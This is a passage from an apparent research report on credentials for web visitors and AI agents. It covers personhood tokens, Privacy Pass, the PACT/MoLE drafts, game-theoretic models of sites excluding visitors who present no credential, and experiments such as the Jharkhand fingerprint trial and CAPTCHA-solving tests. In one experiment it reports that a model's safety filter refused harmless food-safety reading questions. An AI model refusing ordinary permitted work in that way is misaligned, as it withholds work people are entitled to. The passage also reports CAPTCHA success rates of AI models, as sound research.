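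Ana could cheat by sending a made-up number as her nullifier, so her software adds a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the railway that the nullifier comes from a secret belonging to some valid credential, without revealing anything else. Adler and colleagues describe an issuer that keeps a public list of keys, one per enrolled person. Ana proves that she holds the private key matching one of them without showing which.

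If the period were not an input, a ban would last as long as the credential, and the site could build up a history of one pseudonym over years. Leaving out the site would make the value the same everywhere. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an early draft of the protocols behind PACT, computes one nullifier from only the secret and the period. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that such a value either identifies visitors across sites or limits them to one site per period.

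### A state document as the source of trust

This cryptography starts only after somebody has decided that Ana qualifies. Porcelli, an independent researcher, would leave that decision to the state. By December 2026, European Union members must offer residents a digital identity wallet that holds identity data unique to each person. Once per period, or epoch, Ana's wallet would show an issuer that it holds such data, without giving her name or date of birth. The issuer would blind-sign *k* tokens, where *k* is now a number the issuer sets. Her browser would use one token to open a session at each site.

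The site learns only that an issuer it trusts signed the token. It does not have to register with the authorities, which it would have to do if it queried the wallet directly. Porcelli also wants the publisher of every participating site to prove they have the same kind of identity data, so a blogger without that data could not join as a publisher either.

Porcelli derives a limit on how many different visitors one person can appear to be at one site in one epoch:

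*N* ≤ the sum of *k* over all the issuers that the site accepts

If the railway accepts one issuer that gives 30 tokens and another that gives 20, Ana can appear as at most 50 visitors, provided that both issuers are honest and she has only one pseudonym at each. The planned wallets do not meet the second condition, because a user can delete a pseudonym and get another. Porcelli acknowledges that, for now, a person can get *k* more tokens each time they present the wallet under a new pseudonym, so *k* limits the tokens per pseudonym, not per person.

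The limit would be loose even with better wallets, because the same tokens have to cover all of a person's browsing. Someone who opens sessions at 200 sites in an epoch needs at least 200 tokens, and could use them all at the railway instead. That limit would hamper a tout who needs thousands of identities but would hardly affect one who needs a hundred. In Porcelli's ideal version, each person would have one pseudonym per site and no tokens, so *k* would be 1, but wallets cannot yet produce the necessary proofs.

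Porcelli concedes that even the ideal version would exclude people who live outside the EU and anyone without a personal device that can run the wallet. The state could also cut someone off by revoking their identity data. Tokens already in the person's browser would work until the end of the epoch, but they could not get new ones. The scheme deliberately shuts out programs that no person vouches for, though a site can choose to admit crawlers that sign with Web Bot Auth. Ana's own assistant gets in because it can spend her tokens, so the scheme does not separate people from programs.

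### A device or a body as the source of trust

Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, are Privacy Pass tokens that rely on device attestation. The device receives a limited batch of tokens and uses them at sites without linking the visits. Mozilla credits the scheme with showing that rate limits are useful to sites and compatible with privacy. However, that privacy depends on whoever vouches for the device not colluding with whoever signs the tokens, because together they could track the user.

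Google's Web Environment Integrity, which the company abandoned in 2023, would have gone further by verifying the browser as well as the device and its operating system. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control both to the company deciding which devices to approve and to the sites deciding which software to accept. If sites had kept lists of approved browsers, a new browser would have had almost no chance. Mozilla has a commercial interest, since it makes a browser but no phones or widely used operating system, though its reasoning also holds for anyone else in that position.

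Device attestation can exclude people with older devices, as well as someone with a new laptop and a home-made operating system. Cloudflare proposes judging any access method by whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still reach the web. A site that accepts only device attestation from particular manufacturers fails that test, even if it protects privacy well.

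A body scan depends much less on papers or purchases. The issuer measures an iris, palm or fingerprint and compares it with those of earlier applicants, as World does with irises. Adler and colleagues note that nearly everyone has some feature to measure, while fewer people have a particular government document. On eligibility alone, this is probably the most inclusive source. It leaves out people who refuse to hand over biometric data or cannot get to a scanner. If the scheme needs special hardware, a government can keep it out of the country or control who uses it. Scans may also be less accurate for some demographic groups, and so wrongly refuse their members more often.

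An issuer could instead rely on people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers. Vouching can establish that a person exists, but Adler and colleagues warn that someone with separate social circles may collect several credentials. Someone with few connections may not be able to get a credential at all.

### An existing relationship as the source of trust

PACT does not try to establish that anyone is human. Mozilla argues that bots do harm by acting on a scale that humans can't, so a site only needs to limit how much each visitor does. The limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't easily get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or a long-standing account.

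The technical drafts go under the name MoLE. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, describe three parties: the client, the anchor that vouches for it, and a moderator that sets access limits for one or more sites. The authors work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. For Ana, the process would go like this:

1. Her email host, acting as an anchor, gives her browser a few single-use endorsements.
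2. On her first visit to the railway, the browser redeems one with the railway's moderator. It proves that the endorsement came from one of the anchors the moderator accepts, but not which one.
3. The moderator returns a credential with a hidden balance.
4. On later visits, the browser proves that the balance is high enough. The moderator sends back a replacement credential with a higher or lower balance, depending on how the visitor has behaved. It never learns the balance itself.

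The moderator cuts Ana off by not returning a replacement. This fixes the main weakness of plain tokens, which let a visitor who misbehaves early keep a supply of valid ones for that moderator.

Hiding the anchor protects Ana, because its name could reveal that she has an account with a particular organisation, such as a clinic. It also prevents a moderator from giving customers of a careful anchor a higher starting balance than customers of a careless one. Mozilla says that in practice the starting balance has to suit the weakest anchor on the list. A moderator can therefore raise it for everyone else by dropping the anchors that are easiest to join, which may be the only ones some people have. Good behaviour can raise a balance later, and Mozilla proposes private statistics that would show moderators how much abuse comes through each anchor, but the section on those statistics in the architecture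 draft is still a "TODO".

People with many accounts have an advantage, and so do attackers. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, a malicious user who holds *E* endorsements and can make *X* requests before losing a credential can make *X* × *E* requests in total. With 20 endorsements and 50 requests per credential, that is 1,000 requests. Moderators therefore have a reason to keep endorsements scarce, but honest users need at least one. The draft leaves each moderator to decide how many honest users to exclude in order to keep out malicious ones. Under the draft, a credential does not entitle anyone to admission.

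People without a suitable account are left out. They may be new to the internet, avoid accounts for privacy, or use a provider that the moderator does not accept. Mozilla says a site can fall back on CAPTCHAs, account creation or a login, so nobody is worse off than today. I find this less reassuring because Mozilla, in the same post, calls CAPTCHAs ineffective against current bots. If nearly all of a site's regular visitors held endorsements, the site would also have little reason to maintain a weak alternative for the rest.

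The drafts contain one precaution. Schlesinger and colleagues want browsers to randomly ignore some requests for optional credentials, so that site operators stay used to visitors without them. This is a milder version of the W3C TAG's idea of making valid credentials fail on purpose. The precaution has no effect at sites that require a credential.

A moderator that serves many sites can also spread the effects of a mistake, because a wrong judgement about Ana at one site reduces her access to all of them, just as good behaviour at one improves it. Schlesinger and colleagues admit that larger moderators have an advantage because they see more behaviour and their penalties carry more weight.

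The work is at an early stage. The design came out of a workshop in May 2026, after which Schlesinger (2026) announced a side meeting in Vienna to seek wider views. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE, but it does not belong to a working group.

Sites could reduce exclusion by accepting several of these sources, since someone without papers may have a phone or an old email account. But each extra source also gives ticket touts another set of identities, as Porcelli's sum shows. Sellers of scarce tickets will want a short list of issuers, while a newspaper that only wants to slow down scrapers can accept a long one.

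### Anonymous credentials for agents

The same cryptography can serve agents whose operators do not want them to sign with a recognisable key. Rescorla and Barnes reuse MoLE's parts for this purpose in their IETF draft on Anonymous Bot Authentication. An operator registers its bot with an anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The bot then proves to each site's moderator that it holds an endorsement, and receives a credential with a usage limit.

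The site does not learn which of the anchor's customers is visiting, so it cannot use the credential to admit Acme's assistant while refusing a competitor's assistant that meets the same policy. It can still favour one anchor over another, and it may recognise a bot by its IP address or other technical traces.

Rescorla and Barnes list what site operators give up in return. Operators cannot keep reliable allow lists or deny lists of particular bots, and they cannot audit what a bot has done. Two bots that normally visit different sites can pool their credentials to exceed a limit. If registration is cheap, one bot can obtain several credentials. Some patterns of abuse also become harder to spot, such as a bot trying stolen passwords across many accounts. Rescorla and Barnes present the loss of control over individual bots as intentional, because they want to make it difficult to discriminate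 against them.

This would help the hobbyist from the previous section, who could get a credential without publishing a key that points to one person. But the hobbyist would first have to meet an anchor's requirements, and a rule that admits only registered companies would be a higher barrier than anything in Web Bot Auth. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a small number of widely accepted anchors would be easiest for bots. The power to refuse an individual bot would then move from thousands of sites to a few anchors.

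### What a site can do about an abuser it cannot name

A site must be able to tell visitors apart before it can treat some of them unfairly or single out one who does harm. The designs differ in how much of this ability they leave to the site.

| What the visitor presents | What the site can recognise later | What the site can do after abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The operator's address | Block the address or complain to the operator |
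| Nullifier for this site and period | The same holder, until the period ends | Refuse that holder until the period ends |
| PACT credential | Only whether the hidden balance is high enough | Lower the balance or return no new credential |
| Anonymous bot credential | The anchor (or group of anchors), and whether the bot is within its limit | Enforce the limit or stop accepting the anchor |
| Plain Privacy Pass token | Only which issuer signed it | End the session or stop accepting the issuer |

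A site can therefore stop an abuser without knowing who they are, if it notices the abuse in time. A PACT moderator adjusts the balance while the visitor is presenting the credential, so if the railway discovers a week later that an order was fraudulent, it cannot identify the credential used. A nullifier would still be in the railway's records, but would no longer match anyone after the period ended.

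For ticket touting, spam and heavy scraping, stopping the activity may be enough, because the harm comes from volume. But the victim of a single fraud wants the money back. Adler and colleagues note that legal proposals for making people liable for their agents depend on identifying the person, which a personhood credential alone does not do. To identify Ana, the railway would need another record, such as her card payment.

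Porcelli points out that in the version of the Clear Human Web that could run on the first wallets, the issuer sees people collect tokens but never sees their visits to sites. The site sees visits but no pseudonym, so it has nobody to report. The issuer can therefore refuse someone more tokens only on the basis of how that person collects them.

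## Formal models: what happens to those who do not sign

None of these schemes requires visitors to present a credential. Critics of PACT fear that credentials will become compulsory anyway, through what one of them calls a ratchet. At first, a token saves its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, those without one look more suspicious, so each site makes access a little harder for them, and more people get tokens to avoid the trouble. Eventually most sites turn away anyone without a token, although no law or standard requires one. Cloudflare, which is helping to build these systems, acknowledges the danger: "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties."

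A formal model can test whether that argument is logically consistent. Replacing words such as "suspicious" with quantities makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. The model cannot show whether real sites and visitors fit its assumptions.

### When blocking pays

Suppose a site receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 100 abusive ones every hour. Call a request signed if it carries any credential that the site accepts. If 10% of abusers sign, 90 abusive requests arrive unsigned. If a fraction *s* of legitimate visitors sign, the abusive share of the unsigned traffic is

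90 / (90 + 1,000 × (1 − *s*))

This share rises with *s* even though the amount of abuse stays the same, because legitimate visitors are leaving the unsigned group.

Suppose that each legitimate request is worth 1 unit to the site and each abusive request does 4 units of harm. The 90 unsigned abusive requests then do 360 units of harm, so blocking all unsigned traffic benefits the site once it contains fewer than 360 legitimate requests. The site breaks even when 64% of legitimate visitors sign, at which point 20% of unsigned requests are abusive.

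| Legitimate visitors who sign | Unsigned legitimate requests | Abusive share of unsigned traffic, if 10% of abusers sign | Value to the site of admitting that traffic | Abusive share, if 90% of abusers sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 8% | +640 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% | +140 | 2% |
| 64% | 360 | 20% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 100 | 47% | −260 | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | −350 | 50% |

A site that starts blocking at 64% refuses 360 legitimate requests to stop 90 abusive ones, so four out of five refused requests are harmless. Blocking can therefore be worthwhile for the site even when most unsigned visitors are not abusers, as long as abuse does enough damage.

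The calculation also leaves out what legitimate visitors lose when they are refused. If each refused visitor loses as much as the site does, blocking does more good than harm only when fewer than 180 legitimate requests are unsigned, meaning more than 82% are signed. Between 64% and 82%, blocking benefits the site, but its legitimate visitors lose more than the site gains.

The last column changes only the share of abusers who sign, to 90%, so 10 abusive requests arrive unsigned. At 90% legitimate signing, abuse makes up 9% of unsigned traffic, the same share as in the site's overall traffic, so an unsigned request is no more likely to be abusive than a signed one. Blocking unsigned requests would save 40 units but lose 100 legitimate requests. It would lose more than it saved until legitimate signing passed 96%.

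More generally, if a fraction *a* of abusers sign, the ratio of abusive to legitimate requests in the unsigned traffic is

(100 / 1,000) × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *s*)

The case for blocking thus depends on how much more often legitimate visitors sign than abusers. That gap varies with the credential. An abuser can sign with Web Bot Auth for the price of a domain, but will find it harder to get a personhood credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a formal study of the cost of Sybil attacks, notes that the guarantees of World's ID and of Privacy Pass quotas hold only to the extent that people cannot resell the credentials, share them or have automated agents generate them.

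The better a credential is at keeping abusers out, the stronger a site's reason to refuse people who lack it. A weak credential gives the site less reason to refuse them but leaves 90 abusive requests in the signed traffic, so the site would probably demand a stricter credential, which fewer legitimate visitors could get.

### From one site to many

The model so far takes the level of signing as given. A ratchet also requires that blocking by one site makes people sign, and that their signing leads other sites to block.

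Four hypothetical sites have the same visitors and accept the same credential. They differ only in the loss from an abusive request, which is 10 units at a bank, 4 at a ticket seller, 2 at a forum and 1 at a newspaper. If 10% of abusers sign, the bank gains from blocking unsigned requests once more than 10% of legitimate visitors sign. The threshold is 64% for the ticket seller, 82% for the forum and 91% for the newspaper.

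Suppose 12% of legitimate visitors sign for convenience, and each time a site starts to block unsigned visitors, two-thirds of those still unsigned get a credential. Signing rises to 71% after the bank blocks, 90% after the ticket seller does, 97% after the forum, and 99% after the newspaper. About 1% of legitimate visitors then cannot use any of the four sites.

If each block leads only half of the unsigned to sign, the process stops after the bank. The bank's block raises signing to 56%, which is too low for the ticket seller to block too. A modest difference in how easily people can get credentials therefore determines whether one site blocks or all of them do.

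The process is also hard to reverse. Once 99% sign, the newspaper would gain about 11 legitimate requests by reopening to unsigned visitors, but would let in 90 abusive ones. No site has a reason to be the first to reopen. Sites may not want to reopen anyway, since most of their visitors now sign and much less abuse gets through, but the people who still cannot sign remain shut out.

The number of people who do not sign depends on the obstacles to enrolment. In the illustrative population from the first section, 821 people in 1,000 could get in with a credential and 179 could not. If everyone who could sign did so, 33% of unsigned traffic would be abusive. The bank and the ticket seller would refuse all 179, the forum would be almost indifferent between admitting and refusing them, and the newspaper would still admit them.

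These results all assume that the site knows nothing else about its unsigned visitors and that abusers do not adapt. But blocking gives abusers a reason to get credentials too, which would weaken the case for blocking.

### Silence as evidence

Economists call a similar process unravelling. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains it with a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before paying. The seller may stay silent but would face stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges says so, because otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up as well. The reasoning continues down to the seller with one orange. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a general version of the result in 1981.

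Peppet applied it to personal data. Careful drivers let an insurer monitor their cars in return for a discount, and drivers who refuse start to look reckless. He also describes a company that was installing iris scanners across León, in Mexico. Convicted criminals had to enrol, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer. One of its executives said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". The executive was promoting the system and predicting its effect, so this is weak evidence that people reacted that way.

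The theory depends on a trait that people can hide but not fake. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) formalises this by ranking one agent at least as high as another if it can pass every test the other can. On the web, a credential holder can withhold the credential and look like an unsigned visitor, but an unsigned visitor cannot produce one. If abusers can rent credentials, they can pass the same tests as honest holders, and the site learns little from seeing a credential.

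Unravelling often stops partway. Peppet cites a study of American salad dressings from before nutrition labels became compulsory. Low-fat brands printed their fat content and fattier ones did not, probably because shoppers could not tell how bad an unlabelled dressing was. Another study found that when colleges made it optional to submit scores on the SAT, an admissions test, women and African-American applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. Peppet still expects these limits on unravelling to do little for privacy, because insurers and employers are sophisticated and know what information an applicant has.

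A site often knows less than an insurer about why someone has not disclosed information. If Ana's browser presents no credential, the railway cannot tell whether she refused to show one, has an old phone or has never heard of the scheme. In the orange example, she corresponds to a seller who has not counted the oranges and cannot prove that they haven't. Such sellers prevent complete unravelling, because a buyer can no longer treat silence as proof of a poor crate. This uncertainty would protect Ana only partly, because the ticket seller in the model blocks unsigned visitors while most of them are still legitimate, and so can refuse her even when it knows she is probably harmless.

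### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how a community treats strangers when anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

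If names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. A cheat who can change names freely comes back looking like a newcomer. The community can deter this by requiring newcomers to cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them.

The dues have to be high enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Take *α* = 10%. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 1 extra. With probability 0.9 that player is still around in the next round and has to start again as a newcomer. If established players are collecting dues in that round, starting again costs 2 against an established player (−1 instead of 1) and 1 against another newcomer (1 instead of 2). Since nine in ten opponents are established, the average cost is 1.9. Established players must therefore collect dues in about 58% of rounds, because

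0.9 × 1.9 × 0.585 ≈ 1

The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large, players occasionally make mistakes, and fewer than 30% leave each round. The total loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, and those who stay recover only part of it by cheating later newcomers.

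In this model, people have to treat newcomers badly even if everyone knows that most of them are honest, because treating them well would reward cheats for changing names. Sites likewise have a reason to be wary of a hobbyist's agent that signs from a new domain, even if nearly all new domains belong to honest people.

Friedman and Resnick considered charging for names instead. A fee works if everyone values money equally, but in their example a unit of money matters 100 times more to poor players than to rich ones. With *α* at 10%, the fee would have to exceed 100 units to stop a rich player from cheating and then buying a new name. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 units from the whole game, so the fee would keep poor players out. The $100 registration charge that Rescorla and Barnes suggest for bots could have the same fault, since it would discourage a student but not a large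 fraud operation.

Their preferred solution anticipates the personhood credential by more than twenty years. An intermediary uses blind signatures to give each person one lasting pseudonym for each arena, such as a group of support forums or an auction site. Ordinary names stay available, but choosing one signals an intention to escape one's reputation. Players therefore cheat anyone who uses an ordinary name, and in equilibrium nobody uses one. Newcomers who hold the special pseudonym no longer have to accept poor treatment before others cooperate with them.

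This is close to the ratchet's end point, and in the model it is good for everybody, because everybody can get the pseudonym for free. A person who could not get one would be worse off than under the old system of dues, because newcomers under that system eventually earn trust and a user of ordinary names never would. Friedman and Resnick show that this outcome is stable once reached, but they do not model how a community would get there or how many people it would shut out on the way.

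Friedman and Resnick point out that the intermediary would be a monopolist, because two competing issuers could not enforce one pseudonym per person unless they told each other whom they had already served. They suggest auctioning the monopoly, with a fixed price and regular audits. That might keep the price down, but it doesn't settle who decides whether someone is eligible.

### Why one identity each requires an authority

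A community without an issuer would have to tell people apart by other means. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined whether a network of computers could do so. In his model, the computers know each other only through messages, and no trusted party vouches for any of them. He proved four results:

1. If each identity must pass a test of computing power, storage or bandwidth, an attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present 500 identities.
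2. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources and present any number of identities.
3. If existing members can vouch for new ones and *q* vouchers are enough, then *q* colluding attackers can create any number of identities.
4. If honest members do not coordinate when they run their tests, one weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that makes 100 identities.

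A network could avoid these problems if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of attackers. Douceur judged these conditions unrealistic for any large system. He didn't prove this, but it is easy to accept for the web, where one visitor may be using a cheap phone and another a data centre.

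Douceur concluded that large systems need a "logically centralized" authority to stop Sybil attacks, and warned that many already depend on one implicitly. A system that identifies computers by their IP addresses relies on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of Internet addresses and names. A system that uses keys built into hardware relies on the manufacturer. Web Bot Auth similarly depends on the domain name system, which ensures that acme.example has only one holder at a time but does not limit how many other names that holder can buy.

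Porcelli accepts Douceur's conclusion and makes the state the authority in his scheme. He notes that earlier researchers objected to central issuers because it is hard to find one that everybody in the world trusts and because requests for sensitive information scare users away. His scheme keeps such information from websites, but it leaves out people whom no participating state has identified.

Douceur's result matters less to sites that can tolerate some duplicate identities. A newspaper trying to slow scrapers can accept visitors who have five identities each, but an online vote cannot. PACT relies on scarce accounts, much like the resource tests in Douceur's first result. An attacker with more accounts gets more identities, and the scheme tries to make extra accounts hard to get.

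Cloudflare's trilemma, that web access can be only two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem. Cloudflare presents it as a digression in a blog post, without precise definitions or a proof, and all three properties come in degrees. Its example of a decentralised and accountable system is a "log in with" button, which reveals the user's activity to a third party. It cites no widely used system that makes the same actor both anonymous and accountable. Its closest precedent is the website certificate system, in which rules and public logs hold website servers accountable.

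Friedman and Resnick's lasting pseudonyms fit the trilemma, since they combine anonymity with accountability by giving up decentralisation. Douceur's proofs also support part of it, but they concern preventing duplicate identities, and a site can hold someone accountable without knowing whether that person has other identities. Cloudflare does not treat the trilemma as a strict limit. In the same post, it calls decentralisation mandatory for the open web and proposes credentials that are also anonymous and accountable, though it admits that nobody yet fully knows how to build an open system of issuers. A moderate amount of all three may be achievable. The practical questions are how many issuers sites will accept and how many duplicate identities they will tolerate.

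### What could stop the ratchet

Difficulty in getting a credential can slow the process, as the four-site example showed, but only if many people face it. If enrolment takes everyone an hour, many legitimate visitors will stay unsigned, and a site that blocks them will lose a lot of business. If enrolment takes most people a minute but is impossible for 3%, a site that blocks unsigned visitors will lose very little. Making enrolment easier for the majority can therefore make sites more likely to block the people who still can't enrol.

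Sites that value unsigned visitors will wait longer before blocking them. If a legitimate request is worth 2 units to the ticket seller instead of 1, blocking becomes worthwhile at 82% signing rather than 64%. A public library or a government office might value access far more. AI agents may lead commercial sites to block sooner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that sites will defend their income with "identity gates" that check whether a human is present, because an agent can read a page without any person seeing the advertisements. If an unsigned visit is therefore worth only half a unit, blocking becomes worthwhile at 28% signing.

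Offering a way to enter without signing can protect unsigned visitors from exclusion for longer, if it works. Suppose the ticket seller gives them a puzzle that stops 80% of abusers and drives away 10% of legitimate visitors. Until 92% of legitimate visitors sign, letting in those who pass is then better than blocking all unsigned visitors. If AI improves and the puzzle stops only 20% of abusers, the threshold falls to 68%, barely higher than it would be without a puzzle. Better automated puzzle-solving could therefore speed up the exclusion of unsigned people who never use it.

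The same model can test the W3C TAG's suggestion that valid credentials should sometimes fail on purpose. Visitors whose credentials fail are treated as unsigned, so a site that blocks unsigned visitors loses business even if every legitimate visitor signs. If unsigned visitors have no other way in, about 38% of credentials would have to fail before the ticket seller stopped blocking, which few users would tolerate. With the better puzzle, about 8% would be enough. The remedy also requires that visitors cannot retry successfully, because otherwise the site can keep blocking while losing little business.

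The law could also intervene. Peppet compares rules against asking for information, disclosing it and using it. He expects bans on asking to fail because people with something favourable to say will volunteer it. If employers may not ask job applicants whether they plan to have children, applicants with no such plans can still say so, and the others then feel pressure to respond. Bans on disclosure can work for banks, which may not publish the results of official examinations, but Peppet thinks free-speech rights rule them out for most individuals. Such bans might be more practical on the web, where a few browser makers control what most visitors' browsers send. The MoLE drafts advise browsers to randomly ignore some requests for credentials, which is a mild version of a disclosure ban.

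Peppet has the most confidence in bans on using certain information. A 2008 American law, for example, forbids health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums or decide coverage, even if a customer with good results would like them to. An equivalent rule for the web would forbid sites to treat visitors worse for lacking a credential. Web Bot Auth already advises sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, but sites are free to ignore this advice.

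A binding rule would face resistance. At 90% signing, the ticket seller in the model would lose 260 units an hour by admitting unsigned traffic, and would have to recover the loss from its other customers. Peppet expects opposition to such rules from people who benefit from disclosure, who are often educated and affluent. He also describes how institutions can get around such rules. For example, some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' financial need, but can admit more early applicants, who are less likely to need aid. Similarly, a site could stop checking for credentials and instead slow down all traffic from VPNs and data centres.

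Lawmakers might prefer a compromise that lets sites speed up service for signed visitors but not slow it down for unsigned ones. That distinction is clear while few people sign. Once nearly everyone does, the fast service is the normal service, and a site can make the unsigned service worse by never improving it.

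## Experiments: identity and humanity checks put to the test

The models in the previous section depend on quantities that theory alone can't determine but experiments can measure, such as how many legitimate visitors a check turns away and how many abusers get past it. Suppose the railway starts asking for credentials in December and fraud falls by a third. The credentials may have caused the fall, but so may the season or a fraud team hired the same month. If the railway instead asks a randomly chosen half of its visitors, both halves face the same season and the same fraud team. Any difference between them that is too large to be chance then comes from the request.

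Very few experiments on identity checks meet this standard, and the best one took place in shops. Most of the others are laboratory tests, which can show what a program can do but not how often anyone uses one that way on a live site.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India sells subsidised food to poor households through local ration shops. Households used to show a ration card, and the shopkeeper kept the records, so a dishonest shopkeeper could record a fake sale and sell the grain elsewhere. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began to require a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop compared with the fingerprint stored under the customer's Aadhaar number, India's national identity number. This worked only for households that had linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

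*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change with the state's cooperation. A random draw gave the machines to 87 of 132 sub-districts first, while the other 45 kept the old system. The study area had about 15 million recipients. The researchers surveyed nearly 4,000 households and compared what these households had received with what the government had delivered to the shops. The difference, known as leakage, is food that somebody diverted.

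The fingerprint requirement did not measurably reduce leakage. The government still sent each shop its customers' full entitlement regardless of what the machine recorded, and a shopkeeper could check a customer's fingerprint and then hand over less than the full ration.

The average household did not lose much food, though collecting it cost slightly more. But about 23% of households had not linked an Aadhaar number when the trial began, and they received about 10% less food than similar households in the comparison areas. Averaged over all households, that is a loss of about 2% (0.23 × 0.10), which a survey can easily miss.

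In July 2017 the government began subtracting from each shop's new deliveries any grain that the machines' records showed as unsold from earlier months. Many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, so they gave customers less and also lost some of their illicit income. Households bore about 22% of the cut in deliveries in the areas that had received the machines first and 34% in the others, and the rest reduced leakage. The policy began everywhere at once, when the comparison areas already had machines too, so these figures come from a before-and-after comparison and are less reliable than the trial's main results.

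Over the whole period, Muralidharan and colleagues found that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point.

Two of these findings probably carry over to the web. A check can harm people who have not enrolled while hardly changing the average, so a site that looks only at total sales may not notice the harm. And identity records did little to stop wrongdoing until somebody used them to impose a penalty, part of which fell on the wrong people. The railway could wrongly penalise Ana in the same way if it slowed all of Acme's traffic to punish Acme for another customer's behaviour.

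The size of the effects doesn't carry over to websites. In Jharkhand the shopkeeper who operated the check was also the main suspect, whereas a website checks its visitors. A family that depends on one ration shop has more to lose than most people refused by a website, but it also has a legal entitlement and a shopkeeper to argue with. The state imposed the requirement, so the trial cannot show whether websites would copy one another in imposing one.

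### Telling agents from scripts without identity

A site may want to admit AI agents but refuse simple scripts that flood it with junk. A Web Bot Auth signature does not distinguish the two, since a script can sign as easily as an agent. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tested two ways to get evidence that a language model is taking part. Neither requires an issuer, so they might give the hobbyist's unsigned agent another way to gain access.

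The first method is a reading test. The site's software fills a template with randomly chosen facts to produce a report of several hundred words, then shows the visitor a question about it. In one example, the visitor has to say which of two receptors took a higher concentration of a drug to block. The two numbers are in neighbouring sentences, but the report also contains dozens of other figures, including the same measurement for other substances. The software already has the answer because it chose the facts, so it can prepare and check a test in about a third of a millisecond.

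Eight models each attempted the same 100 questions and together answered 96.5% correctly (772 of 800). Answers used 1,647 tokens on average (tokens are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token) and typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Individual models scored from 85% to 100%, so a user with a weaker model would be refused more often. One model missed two questions because its safety filter blocked reports about food safety.

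Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. That is a wide gap, but the better script needs only three thousandths of a second per attempt. If each new question gives it a 21% chance, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%

The site therefore has to limit attempts, which requires recognising returning visitors, the problem that credentials are meant to solve. It could instead ask for several correct answers in a row. Requiring three would cut the script's chance of passing to about 1%, but would triple the work for honest agents and fail about a tenth of them.

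The scripts were also weak. One picked words close to the question's keywords, and the other used a few fixed patterns. A determined attacker would write a script for this test, which had only 40 templates and 291 questions. Xu and Li acknowledge that the site must keep this library secret and replace it from time to time, because an attacker can reconstruct it by collecting enough tests. An attacker could also use a real model to pass once and then switch to a script. Averaged over 1,000 later requests, that single pass would use fewer than two tokens per request.

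The second method relies on visitors' behavior. Twelve people from the researchers' institute each did three shopping tasks twice, which gave 72 visits. Scripts made another 432 visits and agents made 216. Some scripts imitated human mouse and keyboard input or used agents' tools to pass as agents. Four statistical classifiers sorted the visits by features such as clicks, scrolling and timing. They averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best made no mistakes in 600 test visits.

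This result is less impressive than it looks because only 24 of the 600 test visits were human, and those came from four people. Even if all 24 were independent, a classifier that wrongly rejected 11% of people would have about a 6% chance of getting every one right. The test task was new to the classifiers, but the scripts and agents were the same as in training, so the experiment did not measure how well the method recognises unfamiliar software. People also generally moved the pointer and scrolled more than programs did. Someone who uses a keyboard or a screen reader instead of a mouse may therefore be mistaken for a program, and a classifier trained on a dozen colleagues is unlikely to learn the difference.

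### CAPTCHAs for people and for AI

The latest CAPTCHA experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI has made the puzzles useless, mainly because they used different puzzles. Song and colleagues, whose main results are in the first section, also tried cluttered pages and harder versions of the puzzles. The table gives the success rates of the three models that did best on plain puzzles.

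| Model | Plain puzzles | Cluttered pages | Harder versions | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The harder versions covered five of the ten puzzle types and the process check covered eight, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Still, a model's score on plain puzzles is a poor guide to its scores on the harder versions and the process check.

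In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solved 80% to 100% of older logic puzzles. They then designed 27 new types of puzzle, such as mentally folding a box or spotting a shape that only appears through movement. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while the best model solved 5.9%.

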